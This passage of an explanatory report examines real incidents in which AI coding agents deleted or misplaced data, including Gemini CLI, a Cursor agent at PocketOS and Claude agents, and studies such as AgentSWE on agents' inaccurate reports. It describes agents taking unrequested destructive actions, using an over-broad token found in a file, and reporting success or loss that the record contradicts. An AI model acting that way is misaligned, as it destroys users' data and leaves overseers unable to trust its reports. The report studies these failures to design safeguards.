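Only the last account fits the empty source folder, the unchanged desktop and the eventual discovery of the files. Two commenters came close to this explanation before learning of Gupta's correction. Ukv suspected that `mkdir` had worked but that `..` pointed somewhere unexpected, perhaps because the program had reached the project through a link stored elsewhere on the disk. daxfohl first thought the tool had deleted the files, but later argued that they had to be somewhere, suggested the root folder and advised Gupta to keep looking.

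The correction, as suttontom quotes it, gives no count of the recovered files, so it does not prove that all of them survived. It also does not make clear whether they were directly in C:\ or in a folder there.

### Why the files may have gone to C:\

Programs that run on Node.js, such as Gemini CLI, can garble a quoted path when they pass it to the Command Prompt. *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"* (Copilot, 2026), a repair that GitHub's coding agent made to an unrelated program, explains why. Node.js puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside a command to show that it is part of the text, but the Command Prompt does not follow this convention, so it misreads where the quoted part begins and ends.

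Applied to Gupta's session, the fault could have worked like this:

1. The agent asks for `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`.
2. Node.js passes it on as `mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"`.
3. The Command Prompt treats the added backslashes as part of the path and drops the quotation marks, which leaves `\..\anuraag_xyz project\`.
4. A Windows path that starts with a backslash starts at the root of the drive. Two dots mean "one level up", but there is no level above the root, so they have no effect.
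5. Windows creates the folder `C:\anuraag_xyz project`.

The `move` commands contained the same quoted path, so the files would have gone to the same place. Every command would have succeeded and returned exit code zero, so the agent would have seen no error. Its report of success would have accurately reflected the misleading results it received.

This is an inference, as no public evidence shows that Gupta's commands took this route, but a later incident makes it more plausible. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user of Cursor, another coding tool, describes asking its agent in June 2026 to move a folder to a different drive. The agent moved the folder, then tried to remove the old one with a command that had one set of quotation marks inside another, and Windows began deleting from the root of C: instead. Cursor's staff replied that this matched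 known behaviour, in which nested quotation marks can direct a command at the wrong folder. If Gupta's files did go astray for the same reason, he was fortunate that the command was `move` rather than one that deletes.

Gemini CLI still had trouble with quotation marks in April 2026, when kaluchi reported in *fix(core): prefer pwsh.exe over Windows PowerShell 5.1* (2026) that its shell tool failed on Windows if a command contained embedded double quotes. By then the tool was using PowerShell, which removed the marks instead of misreading them. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists fixes for file operations and Windows terminal behaviour in the 14 October 2026 version, but does not link them to Gupta's case.

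Google could probably settle the question in a few minutes by running the July 2025 version on a Windows machine, asking it to create a folder with a quoted relative path, and looking in C:\. Google had not answered Mashable's request for comment when the article appeared. The commenters who tested or described `move` were discussing the command on its own, which would not reproduce a fault in how Gemini CLI passes commands to Windows.

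### The deletion that stayed on the record

As with the Replit incident, the false report of data loss persisted after it was corrected. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the incident to 21 July 2025 and records Gupta's report that the agent "permanently deleted his files". The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated summary, refers to "irreversible data loss" and combines the incident with a separate security flaw.

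*Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, alleges that Gemini CLI deleted a folder called "Claude-code-experiments" without permission, and suggests the competitor's product name as a possible motive. The folder name matches Gupta's, so the post is probably a distorted retelling of the same incident. Counting it as a separate case would mean reporting two deletions when one set of files was misplaced.

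### A reconstructed manifest

The manifest below is a reconstruction. One column assumes that `mkdir` created nothing, as Gupta believed. The other assumes that both commands worked in C:\. The folder name in C:\ is inferred from the quoting explanation.

| Manifest line (reconstructed) | When it could first exist | If `mkdir` created nothing | If the commands worked in C:\ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned destination | Before `mkdir` | Desktop\anuraag_xyz project | Desktop\anuraag_xyz project |
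| New items on the desktop | Just after `mkdir` | None | None |
| New items in C:\ | Just after `mkdir` | None | A folder, anuraag_xyz project |
| Files left in the source folder | Just after `move *` | All of them, or all but one in PowerShell | None |
| Files at the actual destination | Just after `move *` | None, or one renamed file in PowerShell | All of them |
| Way to undo | Just after `move *` | Nothing to undo, or rename one file | Move the files back from C:\ |
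| Expires | Just after `move *` | No date | No date |

The line for new items on the desktop would have been the most useful, because it reads "None" in both columns. The agent only needed to see that the folder was not where Gupta wanted it and stop, without working out why it was missing. At that point every file was still in place, and the worst result would have been a stray empty folder in C:\.

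Directory listings taken after `move *` would have come too late to prevent the error, but they would have settled the dispute about its cause. An untouched source folder would have suggested that the Command Prompt had rejected the command. A single renamed file on the desktop would have suggested that the command ran in PowerShell if it held the first file's contents. If it held the last file's contents and the source folder was empty, it would have supported Gupta's explanation that each file overwrote the one before. A full set of files in C:\ would have shown that the path was misdirected. It would also have contradicted the agent's claim that it had lost the data, and Gupta could have moved everything back at once.

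A preview would have helped less here than in the Replit case. Gemini CLI would have worked out the destination from the agent's command and shown it as the desktop, because the suspected fault occurs later, when Windows reads the command. A person reviewing the command would also have had difficulty predicting how Windows would read it. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a thread about another incident, in which a deletion command was misquoted, one commenter notes that a reviewer would have to interpret the command exactly as the Command Prompt does, "which nobody does mid-task".

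### How a read-after-write check can fail

If the quoting explanation is right, the obvious check, listing the folder with `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, could have passed even though the folder was in the wrong place. Windows would have misread the path again, looked in C:\ and found the folder that `mkdir` had just created there. The agent would then have gone on to move the files, more confident but still unaware of where the folder was.

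A reliable check has to access the intended location by a different method from the one used for the attempted move. The Gemini CLI program could have requested the desktop's contents directly from Windows, without using the shell. The agent's built-in listing tool could not list the desktop because it was confined to the project folder. In practice, the agent could only detect the error through the same shell that may have caused it.

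A check can also be too narrow. The Cursor agent that erased much of a C: drive ended its command with a short Python program that tested whether the old folder still existed. If the folder was gone, the test would have given the same result whether the agent had removed only that empty folder or 200 GB of other data as well.

To check a move adequately, an agent must confirm that the files are no longer in the source folder, that they are all in the destination with the same names and sizes, and that nothing already there has changed. In Gupta's case, the agent confirmed that the files were gone from the source folder and apparently took this as evidence that they had reached the destination.

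### Why a manifest of the project folder would have missed the destination

Many tools that track an agent's changes watch only the project folder. In Gupta's session, such a tool would have recorded every file as present before the `move` and absent after it, just as it would for a deletion. The record would have been accurate about the project, but it would have seemed to confirm that the data was lost.

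A manifest for a move therefore has to include both the source and the destination. Following the command could identify them, but that requires knowing how Windows interpreted the path. Watching the whole drive is more reliable, and Windows can do this with its built-in journal of file changes. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, another report of a misdirected deletion by a Cursor agent, the journal logged about 210,201 deletions in roughly 40 seconds, most of them presumably far from the temporary folder the agent had meant to remove.

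Such a journal would have been particularly helpful to Gupta, because Windows records a move within one drive as a change of name and location, which cannot be mistaken for a deletion. However, the journal also includes the activity of every other program, so someone has to pick out the agent's changes by time and process. The privacy risk is also higher, since a record of the whole drive reveals files unrelated to the task.

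### Could checkpoints or a sandbox have helped?

Gemini CLI can save a snapshot of the project before a tool modifies its files, but the user must first switch on this feature, called checkpointing. The command `/restore` then returns the project to the snapshot. The guide gives the built-in file-writing tool, `write_file`, as an example of what triggers a snapshot. Gupta's agent used shell commands, which may not have triggered one. Cursor had a similar gap in June 2026. Its log of deleted files covered only deletions made by its own delete tool, so it did not show that much of a drive had been deleted through the shell.

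If a snapshot existed from earlier in the session, `/restore` would have put copies of the files back in the project folder within seconds. Gupta would have had his work again without finding out that the originals were in C:\, and the unexplained folder would have remained on the disk.

The effect of a sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach, is harder to predict. Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI*, a security analysis of the program, lists three built-in options: Seatbelt, which exists only on macOS, and the container systems Docker and Podman. Gupta was on Windows, so he would have needed Docker or Podman. Some commenters asked why he had not used a sandbox, and one asked why Google had not made it the default. daxfohl replied that a sandbox alone would not have helped, because the agent had deleted the files inside the project folder, where it was allowed to work.

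That reply assumed a deletion, but the files had left the project, so a container would have changed the outcome, though not necessarily for the better. A container has its own file system, usually Linux, and shares only selected folders with the computer. It would have avoided the Command Prompt's quoting problem, but the two dots would have led from the shared project folder into the container's private storage. If the container had blocked the creation of a folder there, the agent would have received an error and the files would have stayed where they were.

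If the agent had been able to create the new folder, it would have moved Gupta's files off the real disk and into storage that many setups erase when the session ends. The agent's claim that the data was lost could then have come true. Until the session ended, Gupta could have found the files with `docker diff`, which lists what has changed in a container since its creation. Another commenter, hoherd, recommended the command for diagnosing unexpected effects of an agent's work.

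## How accurate were agents' reports of the large deletions of 2026?

In the Replit and Gemini CLI incidents of July 2025, the agents said data was lost when it was not. The agents behind the main deletions of 2026 seem to have reported more accurately. In public accounts of five such cases, no agent gave its user a false description of a deletion it had just carried out. In two of the five, the agent admitted the damage before the user asked.

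The serious errors came before the deletions, when agents mistook live data for something disposable. After the deletion at PocketOS, a small software company, the owner and an official incident record also described the data as lost, although the hosting company restored it about two days later.

### PocketOS and the volume that was not staging

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab, an employee of the hosting company Railway, replied a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts name Railway as the host,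 so retellings that place the data on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, are wrong.

The two accounts largely agree on the sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which PocketOS used for testing, when it met a mismatch in login credentials.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a disk that holds a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
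3. It searched for an API token, a password that lets a program give instructions to Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
4. It sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

Crane puts the deletion at nine seconds.

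When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed that deleting a staging volume via the API" would affect only staging. It had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's identifier. Abdelwahab calls the volume a production volume. The two accounts leave unclear whether the identifier belonged to production alone or covered both environments, but either way the agent was wrong about what it would delete.

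The agent acted on a false belief about state. It may also have misreported that state to Crane at the time, but he quotes nothing it wrote before he questioned it. Its later explanation correctly describes the deletion as unrequested and destructive. The only doubtful phrase is its description of deleting a database volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", since this deletion proved to be reversible.

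### Who decided that the PocketOS data was gone?

Crane made the same mistake when he wrote that three months of reservations were "gone", though he had reasons to think so. Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume, and he quotes a warning in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

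Railway's staff had already given another customer a definite answer to the same question. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked for help after deleting the wrong one of two volumes on 13 April with the same API request. A Railway employee replied that the request deleted the volume immediately and permanently, and quoted the API documentation: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data."

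Yet Railway also keeps what Abdelwahab calls "disaster backups" at another site, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread from the volume to its backup records, "making the backups look unavailable in the UI", so Crane was looking at a misleading display. If the disaster backups covered antjanlaban's volume too, the employee may have reported a false loss. But Railway may have had no usable copy from the right date, or may not normally have opened these backups for customers' own mistakes.

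One remedy from the Replit case was to let the agent consult the company's documentation, but that could have misled an agent here. An agent that looked up `volumeDelete` in April 2026 would have found the word "permanently" and could have cited it when telling Crane that the data was beyond recovery. The documentation described what the request did, but only Railway knew what copies it held elsewhere.

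Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane also credits Cooper with restoring the data "within 30 minutes", but it is unclear when those 30 minutes began. In his original post, Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes a reply, but later in the same post he complains that Cooper had not responded in public. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, so most of the delay seems to have come from establishing that a copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it.

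Crane restored a three-month-old copy because he believed it was his newest usable one. He spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while their customers arrived to collect cars. Companies that had joined recently were still paying through Stripe, a payment service, but had no account in the restored database. Prompt and accurate information about the restore point could have prevented much of this work.

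Abdelwahab writes that the customer was "back up with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently full. Neither gives a count of records or explains what happened to bookings that PocketOS's customers entered over the weekend, which a copy from Friday could not have contained.

Other accounts introduced errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" and does not mention a recovery in its description. Leib calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", while Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) describes it as operated by Anthropic. Cursor belongs to neither company. These errors make it harder to work out who could have prevented the deletion, because Cursor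 ran the agent, Anthropic made the model, and Railway controlled the data and its backups.

### A reconstructed manifest for PocketOS

Railway could have filled in every line below before it carried out the request. The entries are a reconstruction from the two companies' accounts.

| Manifest line (reconstructed) | Entry | Belief it would have corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Production | The agent's guess that only staging would change |
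| Backups that go with the volume | All of the volume's own backups | Any assumption that a recent scheduled backup would survive |
| Undo by this route | None; 48 hours if someone deletes from the dashboard | Any assumption that Railway always allows time to undo |
| Restore point elsewhere | Offsite disaster backup, date not published | Crane's belief that the newest usable copy was three months old |

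The environment line would probably have prevented the deletion if a person, or even the agent, had seen it in time. The command itself would not have been enough, because it identified the volume only by a string beginning "3d2c42fb", and a reviewer could not tell from that whether the volume was in production or staging. A useful preview would have had to translate the identifier into a name, and Railway had the information to do that.

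The line about backups guards against a different mistake. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers could schedule daily copies that were kept for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. A manifest that listed these copies and their expiry dates would have been falsely reassuring unless it also warned that the same request removed the copies from view.

Only the last line would still have mattered on Friday evening. With it, Crane could have asked Railway for a specific copy instead of asking whether recovery was possible. Someone at Railway with full knowledge of its backups would have had to supply that line, since neither the customer's screen nor the support desk's answer to antjanlaban reflected those backups.

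### The Supabase database that a comparison command erased

In late July, another agent confused a live database with a disposable one, but this one reported the damage unprompted. A developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website and gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the site's production database on Supabase, a hosting service. The agent could run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, explains how the mistake happened.

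The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database tool Prisma, to compare the database's current structure with its migrations, the saved steps that had built it. For this comparison, Prisma empties a scratch copy called the shadow database and replays the migrations there. The agent gave the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

Prisma then emptied the live database, as it does with a scratch copy, and began to rebuild the structure from a folder of outdated migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables, which held blog posts and access keys, disappeared altogether because the old migrations did not include them.

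The earlier safeguard in Prisma's push command, which stops when it predicts data loss, did not help with this command because deleting everything in a shadow database is normal. A human reviewer could also have missed the danger, because "diff" usually means a comparison that changes nothing, and it was an address in one of the command's options that made it destructive.

After its usual progress reports, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for possible damage. It then wrote, in Antipov's Russian version, that the database was destroyed, that it was to blame and that it had to tell the developer immediately. The agent noticed a problem, inspected the system and reported what it found, which is close to what a read-after-write check should produce. "Destroyed" was a little imprecise, since most of the tables probably still existed, empty or rebuilt, but it gave the right idea of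 the scope. Neither Antipov nor the AI Incident Database describes a false claim about recovery, so the case contains no known misreport.

The admission spared the developer a search for the cause, but backups helped only partly. The developer had to rebuild the site and refill some of the database from other sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that most of the content was eventually "recovered or rebuilt", which groups original material, such as a restored visitor review, with new work, such as a rebuilt tool listing.

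The database dates the incident to 28 July. One report in the database gives early August, which cannot be right because Antipov's article had already appeared on 30 July.

### Claude Code and the 48,000 files

In the September case, the agent reported a deletion honestly but too late to limit it. A developer, whom the agent addressed as Craig, was working on Windows software for analysing historical stock-option data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had asked Claude Code to copy the files it needed, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the test copy in which the agent was supposed to work safely.

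*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to remove the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These led to the live project.

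The agent's clean-up script followed the junctions and deleted files in the folders they pointed to. A safe script would have removed only the junctions. The script ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as live project files.

After the script had finished, the agent wrote to the developer. In English translation, the message told Craig to stop and read, then said "I broke something", the phrase Fadilpašić (2026) uses as a headline. The admission was prompt and, as far as the published accounts show, correct. It may have kept the developer from running more commands on a damaged project, but it came too late to save any of the 48,218 files.

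The project's Git data was among the losses. Git keeps earlier versions of a project's files, and many developers would have turned to it first. Its index, a list of the files it tracks, survived. According to InternetUA, the stored contents did not, so Git could still display thousands of file names but not restore the files. An agent that checked only whether Git still recognised the project could easily have reported a restore point that no longer worked. As with PocketOS's volume backups, the safety copy was stored inside what the agent deleted. The developer had no current copy in a remote repository, and the accounts do not cover how much he eventually recovered.

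The evidence for this case is weaker than for PocketOS, where the owner and the host both made statements. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the Reddit post behind the story as deleted. The two groups of files add up exactly to the total in the log, but the log came from the script that caused the damage.

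A prompt admission can also tell the user very little. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports another incident, in which the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. The agent responded, "Sorry, typo". If that was the whole message, the agent accepted the blame but didn't tell the developer which files were gone or whether any copy survived.

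### Alexey Grigorev and the Swedish television season

Press accounts of two other well-known deletions include no statement from the agent, so there is nothing to compare with the facts.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, March 2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when he realised that the system was destroying the live site, including its network, services and a database with years of course data. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not correctly distinguish real resources from duplicates that it could safely remove.

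The agent was therefore wrong about the state of the system, much as the agent at PocketOS was. But Nolan does not describe this agent making a false report afterwards, and Grigorev apparently noticed the damage himself. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data. Grigorev later blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent. By letting it carry out the changes from start to finish, he had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion.

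The Swedish case is less certain still, because the people involved disagree about whether an agent was responsible. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. The newspaper's sources say that the production company Mastiff gave an AI agent access to a server, and that the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, disappeared. The season was due to start on 22 November.

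TV4, which had commissioned the programme, confirmed the loss of the edit and postponed the season to the following year. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed "the human factor" and denied that an AI agent had acted independently. Landymore points out that this wording does not rule out an agent acting on someone's instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that nobody has reported what the agent's job on the server was.

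TV4 and the newspaper's sources do agree that the edit could not be recovered and that the team had to cut the whole season again. Lindqvist said the backup had not worked but the raw footage still existed. The incident counts as a real loss of finished work, but it should not count as a case of an agent misreporting state unless someone publishes what the agent said.

### How much time was there for a preview?

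The next table sets the speed of each deletion against the line that would have mattered most. All the manifest lines are reconstructions.

| Case | Duration of the deletion | Decisive line (reconstructed) | Restore point that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Volume 3d2c42fb: production | Railway's offsite backup |
| Supabase | Not published | Shadow database: same address as the live site, 22 tables in use | Partial backups |
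| 48,000 files | 103 seconds | 614 junctions lead out of the mirror into the live project | None confirmed |
| Grigorev | Not published | Resources marked as duplicates: the live site | A copy recovered with AWS support |
| Swedish season | Not published | Backup of the finished edit: not working | Raw footage only |

The developer in the Supabase case wrote that the agent wiped the database within ten minutes, but he seems to have counted from when he began using the tool. Emptying 22 fairly small tables probably took seconds.

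No one could have stopped the PocketOS deletion once it had begun, because Railway offered no way to cancel it. The September deletion took 103 seconds, and the script deleted about 540 files per second on average. Assuming a steady pace, a ten-second delay in stopping it would have meant losing around 5,400 files.

The speed of a deletion doesn't matter if a preview holds the action until someone approves it, as Replit's preview would have needed to do. One agent could have waited for approval when it had to search for a token before it could delete anything, and another when it had to write a script. As reported, neither case involved an emergency in which a few minutes' delay would have caused harm.

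Railway already had a preview of this kind. Abdelwahab describes a feature called staged changes, which collects modifications to a project, including the removal of a database, and shows them for review before they take effect. The agent bypassed it by using the API directly.

A dry run would have previewed the September script's deletions by listing the files without deleting them, and would probably have taken no longer than the deletion. The list could still have misled the developer, because a file reached through a junction appears to be inside the mirror. All 55,550 paths might have begun with the mirror's folder name. The preview would have needed to work out where each junction led and then group the results, so that the developer saw "48,218 files in the live project" instead of a list too long to read.

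A limit on deletions could have helped even with nobody watching. If the script had first counted the files in the mirror without following the junctions, it would have found 7,332. Stopping after that many deletions would have ended the run after about 14 seconds. Some of the deleted files would have been live ones, but at least 40,886 of the 48,218 would have survived.

Whoever or whatever caused the Swedish deletion, a preview of it would have needed to show whether the files could be restored, as well as list them. If the backup system was running but not producing usable copies, the preview's restore column might have listed a broken backup as usable. The only good evidence that the backup worked would have been a recent test in which someone restored a file from it.

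### What the vendors changed

Railway made the most direct changes. In its 1 May changelog, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), it announced that volumes deleted through the API would now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from the dashboard already did. A Railway representative confirmed the 48-hour period in sungkhum's support thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* According to Abdelwahab, the company also delays deleting the backups themselves, so they should no longer disappear immediately from the customer's screen.

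Crane had instead asked that every destructive operation require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway's change does not prevent the deletion or the resulting outage, but it gives the owner time to reverse the deletion. The employee who answered antjanlaban explained that Railway also sends an email with a restoration link for dashboard deletions. That email serves much of the same purpose as a manifest entry, because it reaches the owner independently of the agent and includes a way to undo the change.

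The owner still has to act before the time runs out. Crane's recovery came about 48 hours after the deletion, so the same uncertainty under the new rules could have used up most or all of that time.

The new protection has also confused at least one customer. In the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a user tried to recover data from a deleted volume by detaching it from one service and attaching it to another. Railway's command-line tool displayed a message that the volume was detached, but the tool's listing still showed it as attached. Railway's automated reply explained that a deleted volume is effectively frozen during the 48 hours, and that attaching and browsing do not work normally. By then, the user had accepted the loss of some development data. An agent that passed on the tool's first message would have falsely reported success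 because the message was wrong.

Crane and Railway disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that every token had full power over the account and that customers had been requesting narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Either account could explain why Crane had the wrong token, but Crane's is incorrect if Railway already offered narrower ones. Railway promised to review the process. It also recommends connecting agents through its own server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, so that agents can't find a powerful token in a file.

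Prisma went further and removed the feature involved in the Supabase deletion. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) announced that Prisma 8 has no reset command and no shadow database, and that its migrations verify every step. Without a shadow database, an agent cannot supply the wrong address for one. The post appeared two days after the incident, so the redesign must have been already under way. Madden presents the redesign as a response to a series of such deletions.

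Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, the companies behind the agent, about their part in the PocketOS incident. Crane had pointed out that Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments, and that both Cursor's rules and his own project's rules prohibited what the agent did. Like Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit, those rules were text for the model to follow, and they didn't stop the token from working.

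Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that enforces limits on what the agent can change. A sandbox that allowed changes only in the mirror would probably have blocked the September deletion, because the files behind the junctions were elsewhere on the disk. But Antipov notes that on Windows the sandbox requires WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows. A developer running Claude Code directly on Windows, as this one apparently was, could not switch the sandbox on.

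## When have agents reported changes that never took place, or denied changes they made?

The agents behind the large deletions of 2026 mostly described the damage correctly. Other agents have misreported ordinary tasks that caused little or no loss. In February 2026, an agent claimed to have deleted a secret, but the email containing it was still in the agent's mailbox. In an October 2026 benchmark, 13 of 33 modified agents reported results that were inconsistent with their logs or the state of the system. Such reports do harm by giving people a false belief about the system, which can last a long time because nothing visibly breaks.

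### The secret that stayed on the mail server

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to chat servers, then invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them fail. The study was meant to show which failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. One of the agents, Ash, belonged to Chris Wendler and ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI.

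Natalie Shapira, who was not Ash's owner, gave it a made-up password to keep secret. Ash then revealed on the chat server that a secret existed, and Shapira asked it to delete the email. Ash's mail program had no delete command, so Ash suggested several alternatives, including resetting the whole account, which it warned "would delete ALL emails, not just one". It thought the cleanest solution was for Shapira to delete the message from the sender's sent folder.

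Shapira asked for the reset and confirmed the choice when Ash asked. Ash then claimed that the reset was complete and the secret was gone. But when Wendler looked at the mailbox on the website of Proton, the email provider, the message was still there.

The reset had changed only the mail set-up on Ash's machine. The message containing the secret was still on Proton's server, and presumably in Shapira's sent folder too. Ash had lost its access to email, and Wendler had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

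The false report then spread. The next day, Ash published a post containing the phrase "Nuclear options work" on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for having "accessed and deleted" the password, so it apparently believed the deletion had happened. Even the paper sometimes describes the reset as wiping the email server, which cannot be right if Wendler could still open the mailbox.

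The evidence for this case is strong because the people involved wrote the paper, published the chat logs and inspected the mailbox. But the case reveals little about how often agents make such claims, since Shapira kept pressing Ash to do something its mail program could not do.

### What Ash left in place

Ash made a similar claim after a researcher called Alex objected to being named in a public post. Ash removed the researchers' names from its memory files and said that "the record is gone". But the whole conversation was still in its current session, and another researcher noticed that Ash had acknowledged knowing Alex. Ash accurately explained that it had cleared its long-term memory but not the session, though by then the explanation looked like an excuse.

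The names probably also remained in another copy. Ash had offered to show Alex a comparison of the memory file before and after the edit, which would require the earlier version.

In another test, a researcher asked Ash to add a timestamp to a file and monitor whether it became out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and declared "Setup Complete!" The setup was complete, but a user could easily have taken the message to mean that the work was over. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly warned that this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop, but it left the two existing scripts running.

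### How AgentSWE checked agents' claims

*AgentSWE* tests whether one agent can build or improve another. In its ten Editing tasks, a coding agent called the builder must add a feature to the code of an existing product, often another coding agent such as OpenHands or Aider. The researchers then freeze the result and run it on six cases that the builder has not seen. Five builders each received all ten tasks but delivered a modified agent in only 33 of the 50 runs.

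For each case, the researchers compared the modified agent's account of its results with its effect log (a record of the changes it attempted), the system's state and the output files. AI tools proposed the labels, which the researchers reviewed. They found a contradiction in 13 of the 33 runs.

The 39% is the share of runs in which at least one of the six cases contained a contradiction, so the share of the 198 individual cases that contained one could be anywhere from 7% to 39%. The tasks were also difficult. The best builders averaged only 31.6 points out of 100, so their agents had many failures to misreport.

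All the modified agents ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whichever builder had changed their code. Contradictions appeared in 6 of the 10 agents modified by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and in 5 of the 19 modified by the two GPT models. The builder's code may therefore affect how accurately an agent reports, but the groups are too small to be confident.

A modified version of OpenWiki, a documentation agent, declared its run complete even though it left four of its five required categories of output empty in every case. It also passed every automatic validity check, so the checks would also have misled a user who relied on them.

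### Why a completed log entry was not enough

The OpenHands task deals with a common problem in computing. When a program sends another a request to change something and gets no reply, the request may have failed, or only the reply may have been lost. Repeating the request could make the change twice, and assuming it succeeded could leave the change undone.

The builder had to add a log that would track each change through four stages: queued, claimed, applied and completed. The program had to save each stage before continuing, so that after a crash another copy could check how far the work had got.

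But the program writes these entries about itself. If its code marks a change as applied whenever a certain function finishes, the entry will appear even if no file has changed. The instructions warned builders against a version of this mistake, telling them never to infer success from a returned value alone.

A practice case that the builders could see shows the intended result. A workspace has a local and a remote copy, and each contains a file that the other lacks, such as notes.txt locally and plan.txt remotely (both names are invented). The agent must commit the changes once to the remote copy and apply them once to the local copy, so that both copies end up with both files.

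In test 006, one of the unseen cases, the agent reported that a workspace commit had been applied exactly once. The researchers' record showed that nothing had been applied locally. The local copy still lacked the file that existed only remotely, which corresponds to plan.txt in the invented example.

The program might have caused this by updating the remote copy and then marking the whole job as complete, or by logging the commit when it had only prepared it. In either case, the agent could have repeated its log accurately and still misinformed the user. The agent may also have reported its goal as its result, since the words "exactly once" appear in the practice case as part of the goal.

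Even a record of one local apply would not have shown that the workspace had reached the intended state, because the program could have written the wrong file. To confirm the state, someone had to list the files in both copies and compare them. *AgentSWE* made such comparisons possible by keeping a ledger of outcomes separate from the product's own observations.

An accurate status can mislead in the same way. In test 003, another version of the OpenHands agent cancelled a job, and the job's status remained "cancelled" to the end. The program then accepted 80 late messages that should have changed nothing. Its audit log grew from 1 entry to 81, and its revision number rose from 5 to 85. A user who looked only at the status would have concluded that the job had stopped changing. The agent did not misreport, because it mentioned the late messages in its report.

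### Builders' reports on their own work

*AgentSWE* separately examined builders' final reports in its other two groups of tasks, Creation, where the builder writes a new agent from scratch, and Optimization, where it tries to raise a working agent's score. The researchers counted a report as unsupported only if the builder's actions, the files it delivered or the feedback it had received contradicted the report. Failing a later test on unseen cases was not enough.

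| Final reports | Creation | Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 42 | 19 |
| Claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Claimed completion and contradicted by the record | 6 | 3 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure and contradicted by the record | 0 | 0 |

All nine unsupported reports were among the 40 that claimed completion, a rate of 22.5%. This is a reason to check claims of completion first when time is limited. However, the 21 admissions probably contained fewer statements that a record could contradict. An admission of failure can also be wrong, since Replit's agent and Gemini CLI both reported losses that had not happened.

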